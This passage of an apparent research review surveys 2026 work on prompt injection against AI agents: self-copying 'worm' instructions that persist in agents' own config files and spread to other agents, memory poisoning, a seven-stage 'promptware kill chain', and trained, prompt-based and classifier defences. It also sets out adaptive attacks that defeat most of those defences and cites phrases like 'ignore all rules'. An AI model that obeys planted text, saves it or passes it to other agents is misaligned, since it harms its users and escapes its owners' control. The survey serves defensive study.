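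*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured rates on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. It loads its standing instructions from text files at the start of every session, and it can edit those files. An attacker who gets a paragraph into them has therefore written part of the system prompt for every later session.

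The researchers tested whether one infected agent could infect another by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a malicious skill or sending the instructions directly. They ran each combination of these three routes, three harmful payloads and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried out the payload after a restart and then passed the instructions on during an ordinary conversation.

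| Model | Web page | Malicious skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The infected agent had up to three attempts to achieve these rates, with up to eight conversational turns in each. On the first attempt, success ranged from 22% on Kimi-K2.5 to 62% on Minimax-M2.5. The malicious skills were already installed when the trials began, so the 82% does not measure whether an agent or its owner would have installed one. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

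In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and no agent removed the instructions from the file. Some agents also spread the attack without carrying out its payload, so an owner who looked only for harmful commands would miss them. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instructions in 65% of trials and passed them on in 55%, but ran the payload in only 48%, often because it refused a suspicious command after the restart.

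The attack also travelled further through malicious skills than through direct messages. In chains of up to five agents beyond the first, skills reached 4.8 agents on average and messages reached 3.0. Skill files arrive unchanged, but agents tend to rephrase the messages they send, which makes the instructions vaguer each time.

Zhang and colleagues used their rates to project an epidemic among 40,000 agents. If every infected agent meets k others in each round and infects a share s of them, it causes k × s new infections per round at first. With five contacts, that is 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. If owners clean up a share γ of the infected agents in each round, the infected share of the population settles at

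1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + ks)

For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, this gives about 95% when owners clean up 5% of infections per round, and 37% when they clean up half.

The arithmetic is sound, but the assumptions are pessimistic: every agent meets five others per round, the attack succeeds at its full rate in every meeting, and an agent is just as vulnerable after its owner cleans it up, though an owner who found a worm would probably change some settings. Running OpenClaw in its own sandbox stopped the attack completely in the researchers' tests, but none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

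*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) found less reason for alarm. It studied whether agents would adopt a belief and pass it on. The researchers put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one a system prompt that promoted an idea, such as whale conservation or the dominance of AI over humans. An automated search had refined these prompts over many generations to make them spread. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

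Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The AI-dominance idea infected agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even among the Gemini agents, truly harmful actions were rare. Few of the ideas spread when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents exchanged messages and then lost their context, so ideas could survive only in files. Some ideas spread through ten such meetings but changed along the way. A claim about American technological supremacy became a note about the Linux servers the agents ran on. The most durable versions contained instructions for each agent to copy the text word for word, much like those in Måløy's Word documents.

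A short warning about such ideas in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune, whereas a general warning did little in the error-message experiments described earlier. This is probably because an agent has to abandon its work to start campaigning for whales, while advice in an error message looks like part of the work. AgentWorm's instructions also looked like routine setup steps, so the warning might not work as well against them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited at present. Their results support this for ideas that agents spread by persuasion, but provide less evidence about attacks that look like ordinary configuration.

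### The promptware kill chain

Persistence and spread are familiar stages in conventional malware attacks. In 2011, the defence company Lockheed Martin described intrusions as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages that a defender can interrupt at any point. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Brodt, Feldman and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They call prompts that behave like malware "promptware", and treat prompt injection as only the first of seven stages.

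The paper reviews 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows in how many of the 21 cases from 2025 and 2026 the paper identifies each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Cases, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 21 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or rules | 20 |
| Reconnaissance | The model explores what data and tools it can reach | 0 |
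| Persistence | The text survives beyond one response | 12 |
| Command and control | The model repeatedly fetches new orders from the attacker | 1 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or applications | 8 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or does other harm | 21 |

In the paper's case-by-case table, fifteen of the 21 cases had four or more stages, and six had five. The abstract gives the figure as "at least twenty-one", which covers all 36 cases from the three years, but the totals in the paper add up to 22. No case had more than five stages.

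The count depends on broad definitions. Brodt and colleagues treat an email that sits in a mailbox until a search retrieves it as a form of persistence, as they do text in an assistant's permanent memory. By that standard, almost every attack by email persists. If only the stronger forms of persistence counted, EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack would each fall to three stages, and the total would be 12 of 21. The paper also defines privilege escalation as jailbreaking, yet counts EchoLeak as reaching this stage because Copilot automatically mixed the attacker's email with company data.

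The paper also gives no search method or rules for including cases, and describes them only as "prominent". Twelve of the 36 are by one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, and three are by Ben Nassi, a co-author of the paper. The apparent trend may therefore reflect what a few people chose to try. It is also modest after the first year. None of the three cases from 2023 had four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 (58%) and 71% of those from the latest period.

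The kill chain is more useful as a checklist than as a statistic because it directs attention to what happens after the injected text gets in, and shows why memory matters. In October 2024, Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep checking a public web page for new instructions. The attacker could then change what the assistant did without repeating the original attack, which would be impossible if the planted instructions didn't persist.

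### What criminals are known to have done

Most of the 36 cases are researchers' demonstrations, like the experiments with Word and OpenClaw. There is much less evidence about people who use these techniques for gain, and some of it concerns ordinary businesses.

Microsoft (2026) found that 31 companies had used over 50 prompts to try to plant lasting recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and a hidden instruction saves the name of a cloud provider as the best choice. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that provider and the company signs a contract worth millions. Microsoft found real buttons that carry such instructions. Its count shows that companies are already trying memory poisoning as a marketing technique, but it doesn't measure how often this changes what an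 assistant recommends.

*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It classified 13,799 of 137,014 items as injections, or about 10%. It reports a rate of 18.85% for a smaller sample, but the counts beside that figure, 4,209 of 47,735, come to 8.8%. One of its categories is explicit commands such as "ignore all rules", which people also post as jokes or examples. Moltbook is unusual because its posts are written for agents to read, so the rate cannot be applied to the public web. The rate also does not show how many agents obeyed the injections.

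Reports of financial losses need similar care. Brodt and colleagues describe the $47,000 taken from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, as the first real financial harm from promptware. Freysa was a public game that invited people to try to take the money, and the 482nd attempt succeeded. The paper also cites the theft of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from a trading bot called AIXBT. According to the headline of the news report it relies on, the hacker had gained access to the bot's dashboard, which would not require deceiving a model.

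The compromised coding tools described earlier are clearer examples of real attacks, although several were conventional malware. Together, these cases show that attackers are interested in AI tools and sometimes misuse them, but not that self-copying prompts have caused a large outbreak.

The public record probably misses some attacks. A company that discovers a poisoned memory may correct it privately, and a victim of the Word attack may blame a wrong figure on human error. Microsoft Research found that when agents pass messages along a chain, the source of an attack is hard to trace from any single agent's point of view. Counts of planted text, however, overstate the number of successful attacks because they include attempts that never worked.

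Better logs would help, because an ordinary log may record only that an agent sent a message or changed a file. To find out why, an investigator needs the context that the model had at that step. In a memory poisoning case, the investigator also needs the page that put the text into the agent's memory weeks earlier. But keeping all of this means storing a second copy of the confidential emails and files that the agent read.

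## Training and filtering against injected instructions

A newer model did not stop the self-copying Word instructions, but training can make a model less likely to obey planted text. Developers can also mark the text or screen it before the model reads it. These methods stop most of the attacks their designers anticipated, but attackers who study a defence first have had much more success.

### Ranking instructions by source

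*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed training models to rank the developer's system message above the user, and the user above web pages and tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones. For example, a car sales bot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. The model should ignore an instruction that doesn't fit, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

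The researchers used two kinds of training examples. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. To teach it to ignore incompatible lower-ranking instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them.

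Wallace and colleagues' training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attacks by up to 63% on their tests, but the model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. They assumed that a model should never follow instructions it finds on a web page, which is too strict for a coding assistant that needs to follow build notes. They expected powerful attacks to keep working.

OpenAI's newer method generates attacks while the training is under way. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Their rule starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

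Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower rank can therefore narrow the choice of responses but can't overturn what a higher rank has settled. The training has three steps:

1. Each task supplies a high-ranking instruction (for example, never to reveal a PIN), an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response.
2. An attacker model writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of the model under training, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts.
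3. The model under training answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The checking program is ordinary code because the model being trained might learn to fool a language model judge. Training changes the model's weights, so the model needs no extra text in its prompt.

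Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. On OpenAI's own fixed set of injections against agents, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, with bounties for success, and let them revise their attempts. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the model also checked the answers, the rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks mostly involved simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the attacks resemble direct override more than injection through a poisoned web page. An attacker model trained against the finished defender kept improving, so the defender's resistance had not stabilized.

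The newer rule leaves a gap for agents. Suppose a web page tells an agent to email a copy of its summary to a stranger. One response can satisfy both this instruction and the user's request for a summary, so the two don't contradict each other. A model that applied the rule literally would send the email unless a higher-ranking instruction forbade it. Wallace and colleagues' definition covers this case because it also excludes instructions unrelated to the task.

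Ranking also depends on the surrounding software labeling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how, if the software labels a stranger's text as privileged, the training itself makes the model give that text more weight.

### Preference training on injected examples

Preference training shows the model a good answer and a bad answer to the same poisoned input. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) builds such examples automatically from a public collection of instructions and answers. One example in the collection might ask for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime. *SecAlign* adds a question from another example, "Do dinosaurs exist?", to the end of that example's data. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is the one about dinosaurs. Both answers are already in the collection, so nobody has to write or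 grade them.

An earlier method called StruQ trained only on the preferred answer. With x as the poisoned input and y_w as the preferred answer, it minimised

L = −log p(y_w | x).

This makes the right answer more likely, but it does little to make the rejected answer, y_l, less likely. A language model can produce a vast number of other answers, and the extra probability may come from any of them. SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimisation, a standard training method whose objective includes both answers:

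L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. Each ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. β, which the researchers set to 0.1, scales the difference, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model moves towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, while the comparison with the frozen copy discourages other large changes.

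The researchers tested whether planted text could make a model print a particular word. On Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

SecAlign's weakness is in how it chooses its training attacks. Full adversarial training would solve

min over θ of E[ max over x of L(θ, x, y) ],

which means searching for the worst possible attack on the current model at every step. Chen and colleagues found the available search methods too slow for this, so they used simple attacks that they had prepared in advance. The model then learns to resist a sample of attacks, not the worst ones. Guo and colleagues' attacker model brings part of the missing search back into training.

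A successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), puts the injected instruction at random positions and trains the model on its own answers, so that the training changes less of its other behaviour. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses preference training, but to teach the model five ranks of instructions, which gives it ten pairs of ranks to learn. But according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), attacks that exploit a model's architecture can break defences that rely on fine-tuning.

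### Spotlighting

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the text it receives. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a 2024 paper by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, describes three ways to do this. In each, software alters the untrusted document, and the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the altered text.

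- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the document, for example in place of every space, as in "The^meeting^is^at^ten".
- Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the text as it works.

In a test of spotlighting, GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised 1,000 artificial documents that told it to reply with a single keyword. Delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it from about 50% to about 3%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

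Because attackers can copy delimiters, Hines and colleagues advised against using them alone. For datamarking, they suggested a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. Encoding is harder to imitate, but GPT-3.5-Turbo made mistakes decoding the text, and the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time.

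Hines and colleagues admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting worked. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a less encouraging explanation than the one they had in mind. It found that markers inserted every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted phrases. If so, the model was failing to recognise the attack rather than learning where the text came from. Google expected the protection to work poorly in some languages.

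Hines and colleagues compare the problem to one in early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Using different frequencies stopped accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting is closer to using different frequencies, while the models described earlier that mark the source of each token are attempts to create a separate channel.

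### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate program that evaluates text. An input classifier scores a passage before the main model processes it. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the passage, removes part of it or raises an alarm. An output classifier, or monitor, evaluates the main model's answer or proposed tool call. Guo and colleagues' monitor, for instance, used the whole conversation to score, from 1 to 5, how well the answer followed the ranking.

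Developers can add a classifier without changing the main model, which makes classifiers attractive to sell. Many input classifiers are small language models trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. They miss attacks that read like routine business messages, and they flag harmless text.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company's copilot reads a million documents a month, and one in 10,000 contains an injection. Suppose also that its classifier catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

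| | With an injection | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. An analyst who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100. In general, if p is the share of documents with an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

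p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

If f fell to 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms and nearly half of all alarms would be real. But the usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, which also lets more attacks through.

Automatic blocking doesn't require an analyst, but its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If 1% of harmless pages trigger a false alarm, independently of one another, an agent that reads fifty of them has about a 39% chance of at least one. The interruption is smaller if the software only removes the suspicious sentence or asks the user for confirmation.

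A vendor can do better by tuning classifiers to its own product. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each setting. With Claude Opus 4.5, the first version of the safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, and an improved version lowered it to 1.4%. The test doesn't show how well the classifiers would work against techniques new to Anthropic.

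### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 defences, covering all these types, against attackers who could adapt (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

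The attackers all worked in a loop. They proposed some text, observed how the defended system responded, kept what worked best and revised it. They differed in who or what did the revising:

- The gradient attacker used a model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The researchers considered this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model that improved through training. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
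- The search attacker had a language model write variations on its earlier attempts. It could query the defended system up to 800 times for each case, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO work through the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised prompt to defend against jailbreaks. StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and the jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers rely on training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers.

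The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, look for signs that untrusted text has taken control of the model. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while reading the text, and treats a failure as evidence of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with only a request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the text rather than the user.

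The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo. The median includes only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
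| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defense. The detectors also varied more than those in Maloyan and Namiot's review, where the range was 78 to 93%.

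Meta-SecAlign reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attacker reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attacker defeated StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case and RPO in 98% of cases. The gradient attacker reached 96% against RPO. Data Sentinel reported missing almost no attacks, but the reinforcement learning attacker evaded it every time and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy.

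People did even better than the search. Both attempted 29 of the same scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario and the search ran only once. Among participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Prompting defences can stop some attacks on one model and be nearly useless on another. The study concludes that they gave no more protection than having no defence, but on GPT-5 Mini they lowered the search attacker's success rate from 75% to 69% with prompt sandwiching and 47% with spotlighting.

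Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, so they gave attackers plenty of feedback, including the classifiers' confidence scores. A criminal who emails a stranger's copilot normally gets no such feedback, so the percentages are not the chance that any given malicious email will work. But the criminal can often buy the same product and practise on a private account, where running a few dozen queries takes little effort.

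### Why fixed tests overstate security

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of the problem. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no added defence, but the search attacker succeeded in three out of four cases. A company relying on the fixed test would have concluded that the model needed no further protection.

A fixed attack uses one wording and can't adapt when it fails, whereas a real attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work. Published attacks also become less useful as tests over time, because developers train models and classifiers on them or on similar text. A good score may then mean that the defence has learned to recognise the test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken, using a small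 model, Qwen3-4B. Like their study, it concluded that fixed tests overstate robustness.

A defence can pass an adaptive test because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested a training defence against an automated attacker that learns from its successes. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore does not count this result as evidence of a strong defence, and calls resistance to adaptive attacks "an open question".

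How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) sets a demanding test of defences for agents that read web pages as images. The attacker knows each defence's prompts and decision rules, though not its weights, and refines a separate attack against each defence. The feedback the attacker uses can include the defence's own explanations, which suggests that a filter should not tell outsiders why it rejected something.

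### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI maintains its Atlas browser agent partly by running adaptive attacks against it. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find injections that work on the agent. The attacker model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the text several times before choosing a final version.

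OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which the company hides from outside users. OpenAI reports that the attacker found methods that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. Some steered the agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found the email that made the agent send a resignation letter.

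OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a version trained on such attacks. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

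The routine resembles ordinary software maintenance, in which a company looks for flaws, fixes them and releases an update, ideally before anyone exploits them. But a test can confirm that a conventional flaw is gone, while retraining only makes a bad response less likely. The original attack may still work occasionally, and a reworded version may work more often. OpenAI also has to test each new model, because it may not behave like the old one.

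Unlike a narrow patch, retraining may teach a model to resist attacks that nobody has found yet. Guo and colleagues retrained GPT-5-Mini, and it became better at resisting kinds of attack they had kept out of its training.

Attackers can automate their search as well. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as the underlying models do, and the same models may help criminals. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 system called GPT-Red as the next step. GPT-Red uses self-play, in which an attacker model and a defender train against each other.

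### Defences from 2026

Researchers now test some new defences against attackers who know how the defences work. *MINE* (2026), a filter that needs no training, looks for spans of a document that don't belong with the rest and removes them before the model answers a question. Its designers used full knowledge of the method and its settings to build an attack that planted two passages on the document's topic, one at each end. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of questions and 23.2% on another, where the model answered only 65% correctly.

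These results are better than most of those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the tests were easier. The MINE tests used one attack, written in advance and not refined over hundreds of queries. They also used question answering, where the filter can safely discard irrelevant text. Build notes would be harder to filter, because a malicious instruction there can look relevant.

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds security rules to a coding agent's system prompt. A language model writes the rules in advance, using known attacks or records of an agent's failures, and the rules are limited to 10,000 characters in total. The agent reads them at every step. The method suits companies that use a model through a vendor's service and can't retrain it.

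The researchers tested six models on requests to run harmful commands. Without a defence, the requests succeeded 67.4% of the time on average. General rules written from known attacks reduced this to 43.6%, about the same as with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. When the rules covered only the type of attack in the test, the rate fell to 14.5%, but a company would have to know in advance which type to expect. On 731 ordinary programming tasks, agents given the rules refused an average of 0.14% on safety grounds, but the researchers did not measure whether the agents completed the tasks they accepted.

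These figures are weak evidence about poisoned repositories, because the harmful requests came in the user's own messages. Prompt Guard 2, which is designed to detect injections and jailbreaks, left the refusal rate almost unchanged at about 11%, probably because a plainly worded harmful request contains neither. Wu and colleagues tried two fixed ways of disguising the requests. One of them, which gave the agent a persona, weakened the protection against harmful commands. They did not test attackers who adapted to the rules.

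Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind improved the attacker instead. Their test goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading while the agent was booking a tutor. A model can't pass this test just by refusing dangerous actions, because it has to detect that the instruction came from the wrong source. A group of cooperating AI agents searched for text that would trigger the calls. The agents reliably succeeded, even against models that had seemed robust on public tests, though Gemini was tested with its external safeguards switched off. Every model tested was less resistant when the attacking agents used a more capable model.

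## Attack success rates of current models and how to read them

A company choosing a model for an agent can compare the attack success rates that developers publish. Some of these rates are now close to zero, but they depend on how the model was tested. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had an attack success rate of 0.56% in a coding test that month. In September, its rate on the same 40 scenarios was 90.93%, because the attacker was stronger and an older model could answer some of the requests in its place.

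### The Gray Swan benchmark

The broadest comparison between developers comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Participants planted instructions for agents to find. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

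Gray Swan used the same approach to build its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, gives results for the benchmark's first version. That version had 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the competitors' attacks and kept 1,130 that worked on several models. A model's score is the probability that at least one attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

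Choosing attacks that transfer raises the attack success rates, because the benchmark leaves out attacks that worked on only one model. But it also favours models that weren't in the competition, because nobody was writing attacks specifically for them. Anthropic therefore warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been a target, was not directly comparable with the others.

In July, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. The table gives the rates after 15 attempts, including those reported in Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 for an enlarged version of the benchmark. A dash means no figure was stated.

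| Model | July version, 15 attempts | September version, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
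| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The Claude models ran without Anthropic's safeguards against injection, while the other developers' models ran in their public versions, which may have included safeguards. The comparison may therefore understate Claude's lead. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another developer, and most of the rest had attack success rates between 24% and 53%.

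Opus 5's attack success rate more than doubled between July and September, although the model was the same. The September version of the benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and an older model answered some requests instead of Opus 5. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same version of the benchmark. Comparing it with Opus 5's July rate would show a drop of only half.

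An overall rate also hides differences between kinds of work. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same weakness in Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model from October. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers, but it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of its results in graphical computer use.

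### Opus 5.5 and its caveat

The figures in the table are for models that Anthropic has since replaced. The company released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It upgraded the Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. On every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But the *System Card* also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

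The warning and the test results are compatible if the warning concerns a situation that the injection tests don't cover. That situation may be text that users paste into their own messages, which Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists among the model's differences from Opus 5. An instruction hidden in pasted text has the user's authority because it is part of the user's message, so training a model to rank web pages below users would not help. If this is what Anthropic means, a company whose employees often paste outside text into an assistant should not assume that Opus 5.5 is safer for it than Opus 5.

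### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

The formula given earlier for an agent that reads many pages also applies to an attacker who makes many attempts. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack broke through the model's defences 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The measured rates come from Agent Red Teaming, an older Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes as a test of tool use.

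Newer tests show the same gap. In the last three rows below, the measured figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
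| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula's prediction is too high because it applies one average rate to every scenario, when some are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has its own rate pᵢ, the correct figure is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ across scenarios. This average is never higher than the formula's result, because extra attempts add little in scenarios where an attack has probably already worked and nothing in scenarios where it cannot work.

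A simple example comes close to the Opus 4.5 results. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average rate per attempt is then 4.7%. After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in

0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34%

of scenarios, and after a hundred attempts in 63%. This is only an illustration. The example takes the 4.7% and the 63% from the measurements, so only the 34% tests it, and a more gradual mix of easy and hard scenarios might fit just as well. Similar attacks also make attempts less independent, since a model that ignores one false message from an administrator will probably ignore the next ten.

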